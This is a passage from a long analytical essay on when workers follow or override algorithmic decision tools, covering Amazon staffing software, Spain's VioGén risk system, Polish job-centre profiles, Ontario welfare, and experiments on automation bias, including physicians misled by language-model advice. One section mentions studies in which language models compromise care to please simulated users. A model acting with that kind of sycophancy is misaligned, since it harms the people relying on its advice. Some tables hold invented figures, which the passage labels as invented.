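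According to Amazon's documents, recommendations alone would not change managers' habits, and the company could not measure the algorithm's accuracy unless managers followed it. The second point is partly right, since nobody can observe the results of advice that managers ignore. But Amazon could measure accuracy by enforcing the recommendations only on randomly chosen shifts and comparing those with the rest. Before taking away managers' power to override the algorithm, it could also check whether their overrides had improved results.

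Amazon's planning documents made "hard enforcement" the goal for 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026). Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of its report was incorrect. It said it was testing the tools at a small number of American sites, that the documents recorded isolated observations from an early stage, and that managers still made the final staffing decisions. Amazon would find it hard to leave those decisions to managers if it carried out the plan.

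## Police in Spain and welfare offices in Poland and Ontario

Amazon's warehouse managers overrode their staffing software so often that the company planned to remove their ability to do so. Spanish police officers, by contrast, reportedly accept their risk software's result in about 95% of cases, and Polish job centre clerks reportedly accepted theirs in more than 99%. Neither figure measures how often the officers or clerks were in dispute with the people affected. Caseworkers in Ontario could get the answer they wanted from their software without overriding it.

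### From a woman's report to police protection

VioGén is the Spanish interior ministry's system for protecting women from violent partners and former partners. Between 2007 and early 2025, police used it for more than 7.1 million risk assessments of over 831,500 women, according to *Instrucción 1/2025* (Ministerio del Interior, 2025), the order that sets the current rules.

When a woman reports her partner, an officer, never the woman herself, fills in a questionnaire about matters such as past violence, threats, weapons and the man's criminal record. The officer should also try to check her account with others, including witnesses, relatives and the man. The software then assigns a risk level, which the officer can accept or, within limits, change. Police must complete a first assessment before she leaves the station and can revise it for up to 72 hours.

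Each risk level carries compulsory protection measures. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018) lists those that applied under the 2016 rules. At the lowest level, "no apreciado" (no risk detected), a woman received the same help as anyone else who reports a crime. At low risk, police gave her a 24-hour number and phoned her occasionally. Medium risk brought occasional patrols near her home and workplace, and extreme risk brought permanent surveillance.

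Few women are rated high enough to get patrols. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reports that 87% of active cases in 2021 were in the two lowest levels. The designers had set the cut-offs partly to match the resources available for protection. A woman with a low rating may therefore be right that she is in danger, even if the software correctly rates other women as being at higher risk.

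### Where the 95% comes from

Eticas takes the 95% figure from a 2014 doctoral thesis by Jorge Zurita Bayona. So do González Álvarez and colleagues, in a book that was published by the interior ministry and lists Zurita as a collaborator. They describe officers' agreement with the automatic result as "of the order of 95%." The figure is at least twelve years old and predates the new protocols of 2016, 2019 and 2025. Eticas also cites a 2020 article which found that officers relied on the software more when the pandemic increased their workload, but Eticas gives no newer percentage.

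Eticas infers that officers raise the risk level in 5% of cases. By the time of its audit, officers could only raise the level. But according to the 2018 book, officers who disagreed with the software chose whichever level they thought appropriate, and in at least one case officers lowered it. In some of the original 5% of cases, officers may therefore have decided to give a woman less protection than the software recommended.

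The 95% agreement rate also doesn't show how often officers gave way to the algorithm. If they would have chosen the same risk level on their own in 95% of cases, they may never have given way. If they would have done so in only half, they gave way in nine out of ten disagreements. Officers would probably have chosen the same level quite often, because the officer who judges the result also chose the answers that produced it. An officer who finds a woman convincing will tend to record more risk factors, and then has less reason to change the level.

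Even so, officers have a reason not to raise a low rating, because the measures for each level are compulsory and a higher level means more work for the police. The child welfare workers and judges described earlier often chose a more cautious option than the software recommended, which made them less likely to be blamed. Spanish officers might do the same if extra caution did not require extra patrols. This is speculation, but it could explain why officers rarely override the algorithm even if they don't have great faith in it.

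The interior ministry could learn much more from its own records. The questionnaire has asked whether the woman thinks the man could kill her, and the system records both the automatic risk level and any change to it. The ministry could therefore count the women who answered yes but were rated low risk, and publish how often officers raised the rating. Those figures would come much closer to showing how often officers sided with the system in a dispute, although a woman who fears for her life has not necessarily asked for a patrol. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that the government has not released comprehensive data on VioGén's effectiveness and has refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm.

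### How much a woman's fear counts

In the 2016 version, the last of the 39 indicators covered the woman's own fear, asking whether she thought the man was capable of attacking her with great violence or even killing her. Eticas reports that this was one of 13 indicators that the designers considered critical for the risk of homicide and gave extra weight.

That extra weight was unlikely to determine a woman's risk level by itself. The 39 indicators had a maximum total of about 77 points, or about 2 points each on average, and medium risk began at almost 22. Fear alone could have taken a woman from zero to medium risk only if it was worth about eleven times the average. It could still have raised the risk level of someone close to a threshold, and a woman who fears for her life will usually have other risk factors to report.

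The software treats a woman's fear as evidence about what the man may do, which is reasonable for a prediction because she knows him far better than the police do. But it gives no separate weight to what she wants, so two women with the same answers get the same rating even if one wants frequent patrols and the other wants the police to stay away.

Her answers also depend on how the interview goes. Eticas and the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of survivors, interviewed 31 women who had been through the system, and more than 80% described problems with the questionnaire. Many women report straight after an attack, when they are in shock. One had an anxiety attack during the questioning and went to hospital.

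Some disputes with police began before VioGén produced a score. One woman said an officer called her a liar, so she stayed at the station until the shift changed and reported to someone else, which took twelve hours in all. Another said police refused her complaint, blamed her for the violence and told her to go back to her own country. She travelled to a different city, where officers treated her well and VioGén rated her at high risk. If she had given up after the first attempt, the first officer's decision would not have appeared in any assessment or affected the agreement rate.

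These women came from one foundation's network and do not represent everyone who reports violence. But their accounts are a reminder that officers can reject a woman's story without relying on software. About a third of those interviewed said nobody had told them their risk level. A woman who does not know her rating can ask for more protection, but she cannot challenge the rating.

### When the rating is too low

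In January 2022, Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her. The VioGén algorithm rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the result. Her husband stabbed her to death seven weeks later. The New York Times investigation that The Star reprinted describes her case.

An officer could have raised Hemid's level, though nobody can know whether the extra protection would have saved her. VioGén's two lowest levels held roughly 60,000 active cases in 2021, so some women at those levels would probably be killed even if the software ranked the cases well. Hemid's case is strong evidence that the police gave her too little protection. Whether it was also a dispute depends on what she told them she needed.

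In an earlier case, a woman reported her husband to the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's national police forces, and asked for a protection order. The algorithm rated her at low risk, and officers lowered the rating to "no apreciado" (no appreciable risk) without making further inquiries (del Pozo Pérez, 2023). In September 2020, Spain's National High Court held the interior ministry liable for failing to protect her adequately.

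These officers overrode the software, and the woman would have been better off if they had accepted its result. A study that counted overrides would correctly record their decision as independent human judgement, even though it also went against the woman. The rule against lowering a rating would now prevent this, but it also makes officers keep some ratings that they have good reason to think are too high.

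Eticas tried to assess VioGén's failures using court records of 126 women who had reported violence and were later killed by partners or former partners between 2009 and 2019. Of these, 71 had no protection order. Eticas counts those 71 as women VioGén rated too low, but it did not have their scores. Judges decide whether to grant protection orders, and they may have refused them to some women with high ratings. The records show that many of the women did not get enough protection, but not whether the software, the police or the courts were responsible.

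Other evidence supports VioGén. González Álvarez and colleagues describe a study of 7,147 new reports from late 2016, in which higher ratings went with more repeat violence, even though police were giving those women more protection, which should have weakened the relationship. Some of the system's developers were involved in this research, but an outsider, the University of Manchester criminologist Juanjo Medina, also told AlgorithmWatch that VioGén was "among the best things available" (*In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*). Officers who accept most of its ratings may often be right to do so.

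### The rules since June 2025

A revised system, VioGén-2, took effect on 30 June 2025 and abolished the "no apreciado" level, leaving low, medium, high and extreme. The Interior Ministry explained that the old label seemed to conflict with reality, since some women who received it later suffered serious attacks. The new label is more accurate, but changing a woman's level from "no apreciado" to "low" does not by itself give her more protection.

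The change also means that any future agreement rate would not be comparable with Zurita's. Officers can no longer raise a rating from "no apreciado" to low, so the rate could rise even if they were as willing to disagree as before.

The order describes the final decision as the officer's, whether or not the officer agrees with the software. In practice, officers can only raise the risk level, and only because of signs that the questionnaire does not cover. If the current questionnaire still asks whether a woman is afraid, as earlier versions did, an officer could tell a frightened woman that the software has already taken her fear into account. She would have a stronger case if she mentioned something the questionnaire does not cover, such as the man she fears waiting outside her office that morning.

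Police must now tell a woman her risk level in a way that leaves a record and explain the most important risk factors, which should make it easier for her to object. They also agree on a personal safety plan with her, mainly to help her judge her risk correctly. That makes sense for a woman who underestimates the danger. But an officer could also use the plan to persuade a woman with a low rating that she is worrying too much, even though she may have the better information.

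A woman may also want less protection than the software recommends. If she clearly and repeatedly refuses it, police can close her case, but only if the risk is low or medium and no court measures are in force. They must first ask why she is refusing and try to find a way to continue. A hospital patient who understands the danger can usually refuse treatment, but a woman at high or extreme risk cannot end police protection just by refusing it. The man may have threatened her, and officers may find it hard to tell. Police therefore follow the software against the wishes of some women who refuse freely, in order to protect others who have been coerced.

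### Poland's three profiles

Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people with software in 2014. A clerk entered details such as age, disability and time out of work, along with answers from an interview. The software used these to calculate how far the person was from finding a job and how ready they were to work, then assigned them one of three profiles.

The profile determined what help the job centre could offer. People in the first profile, whom the software considered easiest to employ, mainly got help finding vacancies. People in the second could get the widest range of support, including training and subsidised work. People in the third, whom it considered hardest to employ, could get only a few specialised programmes, which many job centres did not run. A few points could therefore make someone who wanted a training course ineligible for one.

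Clerks could change the profile, but reportedly did so in only 0.58% of cases. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that studied the scheme, reported that this was because clerks had little time to consider each case, worried about how their supervisors would react, and believed the computer was objective. Only the last reason is automation bias, since a clerk who was short of time or worried about a supervisor's reaction might think the profile was wrong and still leave it in place.

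This figure is harder to explain by independent agreement than Spain's. Even if clerks would have chosen the same profile as the software for 95% of people, they must have gone along with the software in about 88% of the remaining cases to make so few changes. They could have gone along with it in less than half of their disagreements only if they independently agreed with it about 99% of the time, which seems unlikely when both are sorting people into three groups. The calculation assumes that clerks did not adjust the answers beforehand to get the profile they wanted.

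It also does not show how often unemployed people lost disputes. Some presumably thought their profile was right, and others may not have known that a different one would have entitled them to more. It is also unclear whether the few changes helped the people concerned, since a clerk could move someone into the third profile as well as out of it.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the scheme in 2018, because the government had used a ministerial regulation, not a statute, to set out which personal data job centres would collect. The government abolished the profiles in 2019. As in Arkansas, the court objected to how the government had made the rules, and did not decide whether the profiles were accurate or whether clerks should have overridden more of them.

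### Changing the inputs in Ontario

Jennifer Raso, a legal scholar, studied caseworkers in Ontario Works, the Canadian province's welfare programme, after it introduced new case management software. She found that caseworkers adjusted what they entered into the software to get the result they thought was right. Australia's aged care assessors could similarly adjust their entries, but the evidence of workers doing so comes from Ontario.

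Changing the inputs can greatly inflate an agreement rate. Suppose caseworkers handle 1,000 applications and think the software would give the wrong answer in 100 of them. If they change the inputs in those 100 cases to get the answer they want, every final decision will match the software's output and the agreement rate will be 100%, even though the caseworkers got their way in every disagreement. Polish clerks who did this would have made their override rate look lower than it was.

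Raso's findings do not show how often this happens, and there is no Ontario percentage to compare with the Spanish and Polish ones. An auditor could look for answers that were changed just before a decision, but some of those changes may be corrections of honest mistakes.

A caseworker who thinks a welfare applicant deserves help can enter the details that produce a payment, but one who distrusts the applicant can use the same discretion to prevent it. If the caseworker does not document the change, an applicant who is denied payment will have difficulty finding out whether the rules, the software or the caseworker was responsible.

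### A complaint in Rotterdam

In December 2021, five welfare recipients spoke to a committee of Rotterdam's city council about how the city had treated them. One of them, Mrs Ceylan, said three municipal employees had searched her home, including her bedroom and laundry basket. She suspected that staff were also using people's data "to analyze and frame us," and demanded to see everything the city held on her. *The Digital Welfare State*, Kersing's 2026 dissertation on data-driven welfare in Rotterdam, opens with her statement.

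Kersing argues that data systems have gained a leading role in welfare decisions, but Ceylan's complaint was at least as much about the staff, whom she called "control freaks." Her statement does not show whether software prompted the search or her caseworker would have ordered it anyway. If the caseworker already distrusted her, giving the caseworker more power to override the software might not have helped.

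Earlier research reviewed by Kersing found that welfare recipients often do not know that their municipality collects and uses their data. When something goes wrong, many lack the knowledge or resources to challenge the decision. They may dispute a home search or a lost payment without learning that a system's output led to it, and a caseworker who knows this can let them keep arguing about something else.

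## Experiments on why people follow or reject a system's advice

Mrs Ceylan's caseworker might have ordered the search of her home even without a risk score, and nobody can rerun the case to find out. Experimenters can approximate a rerun by giving many people the same file and changing only the advice that comes with it. But most participants are volunteers deciding about strangers on a screen, and they don't risk being sued or fired for their decisions.

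### Algorithms compared with human experts

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test for automation bias and for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice mainly when it confirms one's beliefs. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

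In an experiment with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. Another experiment, with 904 people, had the same result. It also varied the teachers' ethnic background, and participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This bias was about as strong when the prediction came from the expert as when it came from the algorithm, so replacing the software with a human adviser would not have protected the teacher.

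In the final experiment, 1,345 Dutch civil servants did not show selective adherence. They took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, using a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may differ from the general public even without a scandal, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

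### Professionals overseeing a biased model

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Germany and Italy. Each of them chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times, as Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers in a timed task and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

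About a third of the professionals decided without a recommendation. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw those of a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told people which model's recommendations they were seeing, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

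The professionals were no less likely to follow the generic model. Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. Deciding by coin toss would have matched the advice in 50% of cases. If the professionals would have agreed with the model half the time without its advice, the equation for the share of disagreements in which a worker yields gives (0.55 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 10%. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice.

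Even this weak influence changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model, and with the generic model they discriminated against women and Italians. Human review therefore did not filter out the bias, even though the reviewers knew about it.

The professionals followed the generic model more often when its recommendations matched their own preferences. This doesn't establish selective adherence, because they would have picked those applicants even if they had ignored the model. A better test is whether their preferences affected their choices more when a model's advice supported them. Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals' preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices about equally with either model and with none.

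The researchers also interviewed 13 participants, who saw their job as representing their employer. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, but their answers suggest that the power to override does little to help applicants if the employer is happy with the biased result.

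### How a score changes the weight of risk

A score can affect a decision even when it doesn't change what the worker believes about the person. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this with 2,140 Americans from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. About half decided whether to jail defendants before trial, and the rest considered applications for government home improvement loans. Judges are supposed to weigh risk against a defendant's liberty, and the loans are meant to help people with low incomes, so neither decision should depend on risk alone.

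Green and Chen needed to know how risky participants thought each person was, but asking them would have made them think about risk. They therefore had a quarter of the participants estimate risks and the others make decisions, and showed the score to some people in each group. The average estimate for each defendant or applicant then stood in for what the deciders believed. The model they fitted, leaving out terms for individual participants and cases, was:

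log odds of refusal = a + b·r + c·s + d·r·s

A refusal means jailing a defendant or rejecting a loan, r is the perceived risk in units of ten percentage points, and s is 1 if the person deciding saw the score and 0 otherwise. If the score changed only people's beliefs about risk, c and d would both be zero.

For loans, seeing the score lowered the average perceived risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, which should have led to many more approvals. But it also made people more cautious, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. At a perceived risk of 30%, an applicant's chance of rejection was 8.7% without the score and 18.8% with it. Green and Chen estimate that the extra caution raised rejections by 8.3 percentage points above what the better predictions alone would have produced.

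For defendants, c was −1.14 and d was 0.27. Seeing the score therefore made people more lenient when they perceived a risk below about 42% (1.14/0.27 = 4.2 units of ten points) and harsher when they perceived a higher risk. Detention fell overall, but less for Black defendants, whose perceived risk was higher on average. In simulations, the change in how people weighed risk widened the racial gap by 1.9 points.

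A loan applicant could therefore convince an official that she was a modest risk and still do worse than if the official had never seen a score. The official might not realise why. Participants who saw the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who did not, even though they gave risk more weight. The participants were laypeople, though, and the method uses one group's estimates to represent another group's beliefs. Green and Chen point to research in which judges and financial professionals showed many of the same biases as laypeople. That research makes the result more worrying, but it does not show that officials would behave this way.

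### Advice from language models

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared how accurately 46 physicians answered questions about medical cases alone and with help from a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with the model. When physicians had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted the correct answer 64.3% of the time. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their correct answer 64.6% of the time.

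The physicians were easier to persuade when the model's advice included a citation, whether or not the advice was right. With a citation, they adopted correct answers 77% of the time, compared with 34% without one, and resisted incorrect answers only 35% of the time, compared with 92%. The cited answers may also have been more convincing in other ways, since the comparison is simply between answers that had a citation and answers that didn't. Still, a nurse or patient who disagrees with the software seldom has a source ready to cite.

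Doctors also defer more when they are unsure. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), clinicians considered an AI's treatment recommendations for patients in intensive care. Three either followed the AI completely or decided alone. They followed it in three of their nine decisions, mostly because they felt uncertain. One went along with the AI when "ambivalent" about a patient, then flatly rejected its dose for another. Two other clinicians accepted at least part of every recommendation and often stressed that the AI used objective data. If this is typical, patients may find it hardest to prevail in borderline cases, where their own account could be most useful.

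Caseworkers have also tested a chatbot based on a language model, which Nava built to explain the rules of benefits such as food stamps. Nava describes a randomised trial in which 125 caseworkers answered hypothetical questions from clients. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot improved their accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains on the hardest questions. In a separate 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, use of the chatbot tended to decline over time. These caseworkers had little reason for conflict with their clients, since both wanted the client to get whatever the rules allowed. The trial is good evidence that advice can help caseworkers, but it doesn't show whether they would side with a client who contradicted that advice.

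### Deciding before seeing the score

Experimenters have tried several ways of getting people to use advice more sensibly. Green and Chen compared some of them in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a 2019 experiment in which 1,156 participants estimated defendants' risks and 732 estimated borrowers' risks. Each estimate scored 1 minus the squared difference between it and what actually happened, so somebody who always answered 50% would get 0.75.

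| What participants saw | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| No risk score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Risk score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Risk score, after making their own estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Risk score, then the real outcome of each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| The tool alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People who made their own estimate before seeing the score did slightly better than those who saw it straight away, and they showed much less racial bias. Green and Chen measured how far the score moved people from the unaided estimate towards the tool's. When the tool rated a defendant as riskier than people otherwise would, participants who saw the score straight away moved 50% of the way for Black defendants but only 12% for white ones. Estimating first cut that gap from 38 percentage points to 7.

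Part of this improvement may come from how it was measured. For people who estimated first, the starting point was their own estimate, which could already include their racial bias. For everyone else, it was the average estimate of people who had seen no score. But a simpler measure, the racial gap in how far people's final answers departed from the tool's, also fell, from 2.3 points to 0.6. So deciding first probably reduces bias, at least among laypeople.

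Making their own estimate first did not help people notice when the tool was wrong. Participants who did so tended to rate the tool as more accurate when it had performed worse on their cases. The Douglas County teams, who also decided before seeing the score, could disregard a score without knowing whether it was mistaken.

Green and Chen also tried filling in the tool's estimate in advance, so that participants had to change it if they disagreed. This made no significant difference to accuracy compared with only showing the estimate. Defaults seem to matter much more in offices, where changing one can require a supervisor's approval.

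### Explanations, training and added effort

Explanations have mostly failed to help people use an algorithm's advice better. Green and Chen told some participants which factors had raised or lowered the score, but they were no more accurate than participants who saw only the score. In an experiment its researchers describe in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard bad advice even after the algorithm was explained to them and they had used it for several rounds.

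*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found much the same with AI advice that drew on more than one kind of input. The AI was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, or 30.5% in total. They therefore rejected about 28% of the correct advice (20.8/75) and 39% of the incorrect advice (9.7/25), which meant about two correct recommendations rejected for every incorrect one. Breaking the advice down or explaining it in words changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

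Training can make people's estimates worse, as it did when Green and Chen showed participants what had happened after each case. A defendant either returns to court or does not, so many participants began answering 0% or 100%, although the right answer for most defendants is somewhere in between. An office that tells staff about every case that went badly might make them overconfident in the same way.

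A warning about errors seems more promising. In an experiment on shortlisting job applicants, people who learned that the system could make mistakes checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but people reminded of their responsibility for the decision did not. The reminder was a weak form of accountability, since nobody was going to question them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier research in which accountability to other people did reduce automation bias. The effect of accountability probably depends on what people expect to answer for, because a judge who has to explain an override has a reason to think harder but also a reason not to override.

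Another approach makes it harder to follow advice without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues had people wait for an AI's advice, ask for it, or decide before seeing it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective ones least. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) put an extra button in front of a language model's answers and reminded users how their own expertise compared with the model's. People consulted the model less, with little change in accuracy. But they changed how often they consulted it on topics without the extra button too, so an agency that adds effort for one kind of case may change how often workers consult the system on others.

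### Why staff may behave differently

Volunteers may defer less than staff because disagreeing with the system has almost no consequences for them. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* overrode nearly a third of the AI's recommendations, while Polish job centre clerks reportedly almost never changed the computer's profiles. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but the clerks, unlike the volunteers, had supervisors to worry about. Staff can also use a recommendation to protect themselves from blame, as Albright argues Kentucky's judges did, which anonymous volunteers have no need to do.

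Volunteers might also have reasons to defer more. They have no experience of similar cases, no professional pride to defend and nobody in pain in front of them. Someone whose pay depends on finishing a task quickly may find it easiest to accept the computer's answer. Some judges dislike the idea of a tool replacing or monitoring them, which gives them a reason to resist it that volunteers lack.

Deference in a real office could therefore be higher or lower than in an experiment. Results about how people process advice, such as their trouble spotting errors, seem more likely to carry over than the percentage who follow it. Field trials with real staff, such as the Colorado one in *Better Together?*, avoid this problem, but the Colorado researchers could not randomise whether a mother objected to an investigation.

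### The missing experiment

Very few studies, if any, seem to have asked human workers to decide between a person's stated wish and an algorithm's conflicting recommendation. The closest ones test AI systems instead of staff. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) varied what patients said they wanted and measured how language models responded. Its researchers turned some of a set of 98,759 notes by community health workers, pharmacists and care coordinators into 22 short cases, but used only two cases in one phase and one in the other.

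*When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) also tested AI systems, using simulated caregivers who had no preference, preferred an inferior option or preferred the best one. In some versions the caregiver only stated the preference, while in others the caregiver's personality added social pressure. Separating preference from pressure would be useful in a study of nurses too, because a nurse might give in to a patient's anger without considering what the patient wants.

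Such a study could use the bed alarms that many Australian patients disliked. Nurses would read about patients who understand their risk of falling and for whom software recommends an alarm. Depending on the version, the patient would say nothing about the alarm, ask for it or refuse it, and declining the alarm would take the nurse either one click or a written justification and a manager's approval. The medical facts and the recommendation would stay the same across all six versions of each case. Another group of nurses would decide without a recommendation, to show how often nurses would use an alarm anyway.

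Suppose the results for silent patients and patients who refused were as follows.

| Share of nurses who use the alarm | Patient says nothing | Patient refuses |
|---|---|---|
| One click to decline | 80% | 30% |
| Manager's approval needed to decline | 90% | 75% |

In these invented figures, a patient's refusal lowers the use of alarms by 50 points when nurses can easily decline the recommendation, but by only 15 when they need approval to decline it. The approval rule would have removed most of the patient's influence, and teaching nurses about automation bias would do little to restore it. If refusals made hardly any difference even when declining took one click, the problem would more likely be how nurses regard patients' wishes.

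If each nurse judged 12 patients, two in each version, the study would need around 400 nurses for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between those two effects. This assumes that about half the nurses use the alarm and that each decision is independent. The Joint Research Centre recruited more than three times as many professionals. The researchers could also have a physiotherapist or a daughter state the same objection in the same words, to test whether nurses respond to the objection itself or to the person making it.

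The proposed study would report the share of disputes decided in the system's favor, because its results should not depend on who was right. Most experiments on advice score people on accuracy, which is hard to judge in medicine. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study, had independent specialists confirm that its "unsafe" recommendations were inappropriate, but acknowledges the argument that sepsis treatment has no ground truth. Accuracy is also the wrong measure when a patient objects to an alarm because they dislike it.

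A questionnaire can't reproduce a nurse's fear of losing her registration. A hospital could study the effect of that fear by changing the approval rule on randomly chosen wards, then recording what patients ask for and how often they get it.

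## When following the system is the right decision

An experiment on bed alarms could measure how often patients' objections succeed, but not how often they should. A nurse who removed the alarm whenever a patient objected would remove it from some who are too confused to remember that they cannot walk. Similarly, a screener who closed every report that parents objected to would leave some children in danger. Workers therefore need some way to tell which objections should prevail.

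### Statistical rules against expert judgement

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared experts' forecasts with those of simple formulas. Across twenty studies of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, the formulas consistently matched or beat the experts. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* quotes Daniel Kahneman as saying that clinical psychologists responded with "hostility and disbelief." Later evidence mostly supported Meehl. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health* cites a review by Grove and Meehl, which concluded that the vast majority of 136 studies favoured statistical methods.

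These studies mainly tested how well people combine information, not how well they collect it. A statistical tool can include items that a clinician has to judge, as *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* explains, but it combines them into a result by fixed rules. A formula weighs each item the same way every time, which a tired or busy person may not do.

According to *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, statistical models also beat clinicians who could gather whatever information they preferred. That is a serious problem for the argument that experts judge better than a formula because they have met the person, and for a worker who overrides a score because of an impression formed in an interview.

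The same review cautions that simple rules of thumb sometimes beat statistical models, and that many reviews are hard to apply to a particular clinic because they pool results from fields as different as finance and medicine. The older studies also compared the expert against the formula, but a frontline worker has both their own judgment and the score, so the relevant test is whether the worker's overrides improve on the score. *Betting Against the Odds* describes overrides in the prison and probation system as "largely understudied." The bail research is not encouraging, since nine in ten judges did worse than the formula.

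Meehl allowed for exceptions. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and you know that he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula. But people tend to find too many exceptions of this kind.

A model can also predict poorly and still be better than clinicians' judgment. Critics of suicide prediction models object that most suicides occur among patients rated low risk, and that acting on the predictions would expose many patients who will never kill themselves to intrusion or coercion. In response, *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* raises the question of whether clinicians' evaluations are any more accurate. If they are not, the model's errors are no reason to prefer the clinician, though they may still be a reason to coerce fewer people, whether a model or a clinician makes the prediction.

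### Fairness to people who are not in the room

A worker hears one person's objection, but the decision may affect others. Suppose two women with the same needs apply for home care, and only one persuades her assessor to add five hours. That is unfair to the other woman, and if the budget is fixed, she or somebody else may wait longer for care.

The successful applicant may simply be more articulate, or more likeable. Some philosophers claim that doctors believe patients less when they do not use medical language. Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen (2025) point out in *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare* that nobody has tested this claim. But it is plausible, and if it is true, discretion will tend to favour educated people.

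Articulate people keep some of their advantage under a formula, because they also give better answers to the assessor's questions. A man too proud to admit that he struggles with the stairs gets the same low score as someone who climbs them easily. A formula can also be consistently wrong, as Arkansas's was about cerebral palsy.

Consistency is therefore a better argument for how workers should override the system than for never overriding it. If an assessor has a good reason to give one person more hours, everybody in the same position should get them. If the same reason keeps coming up, the agency should change the formula so that people don't need a sympathetic assessor to get those hours.

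The scarcity argument depends on the formula ranking people by need. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* describes a 2019 study of software from Optum, a health services company, which hospitals used to manage the care of more than 200 million Americans. The software used a patient's health care costs as a proxy for need and gave Black patients lower scores than white patients who were equally sick. A worker who followed it to protect scarce care would have sent some of that care to patients who needed it less.

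The argument also works only if care denied to one person goes to another. When UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for Dolores Millam's nursing home stay, the money it saved did not necessarily pay for anyone else's treatment. Scarcity is also rarely a reason to force a service on someone who refuses it, since a refusal usually leaves more for others.

Children are the clearest case of a third party at risk. Parents who object to an investigation are also deciding for their child, and a small child can't call the hotline to disagree. But investigations can harm children too, so the possible danger doesn't justify following every high score, or following a low score when a teacher is worried about bruises. A screener concerned for the child should demand better evidence before dismissing a warning, whether it comes from the software or a person.

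### What the person knows

The affected person often has information that the system lacks. Kathryn, whose medical practice dismissed her over an opioid risk score, could have told a doctor that some of the prescriptions on her record were for her dogs. Relatives may have such information too. *The ethical application of artificial intelligence in digital health* notes that people who care for chronically ill patients see day-to-day changes in symptoms that formal systems easily overlook.

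A broader objection is that a prediction about a group does not answer a claim about an individual. Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, argues that doctors cannot legitimately apply population patterns to a single patient without considering that patient's situation. A complete ban on group evidence would rule out most of medicine, since a doctor recommending a drug and an experienced nurse with a hunch are also relying on what happened to other people.

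Pozzi's more modest demand is reasonable. A risk of 80% describes people who share the features the system recorded. Once a doctor learns about the dogs, Kathryn belongs to a different group with a different risk. So in most disputes, objecting to a group prediction amounts to claiming that the system has missed something relevant.

The objection to judging a person by group statistics is stronger when the decision amounts to an accusation. If 80% of patients with a certain score misuse opioids, a doctor may have reason to prescribe cautiously to them. But it would still be wrong to tell one of them, on that evidence alone, that she is misusing opioids, because a doctor who said this to all of them would falsely accuse one in five.

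### How informative an objection must be

Suppose a score gives 1,000 people an unfavourable result and is correct for 800 of them. A worker who always follows it is right in 80% of these cases. A colleague follows it unless the person objects, and then always overrides it. If there are only two possible decisions, each override either corrects a mistake or creates one, so the colleague's accuracy depends on who objects.

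| Objections when the score is right | Objections when the score is wrong | Accuracy if the worker overrides every objection |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 800 | 180 of 200 | 90% |
| 240 of 800 | 180 of 200 | 74% |
| 800 of 800 | 200 of 200 | 20% |

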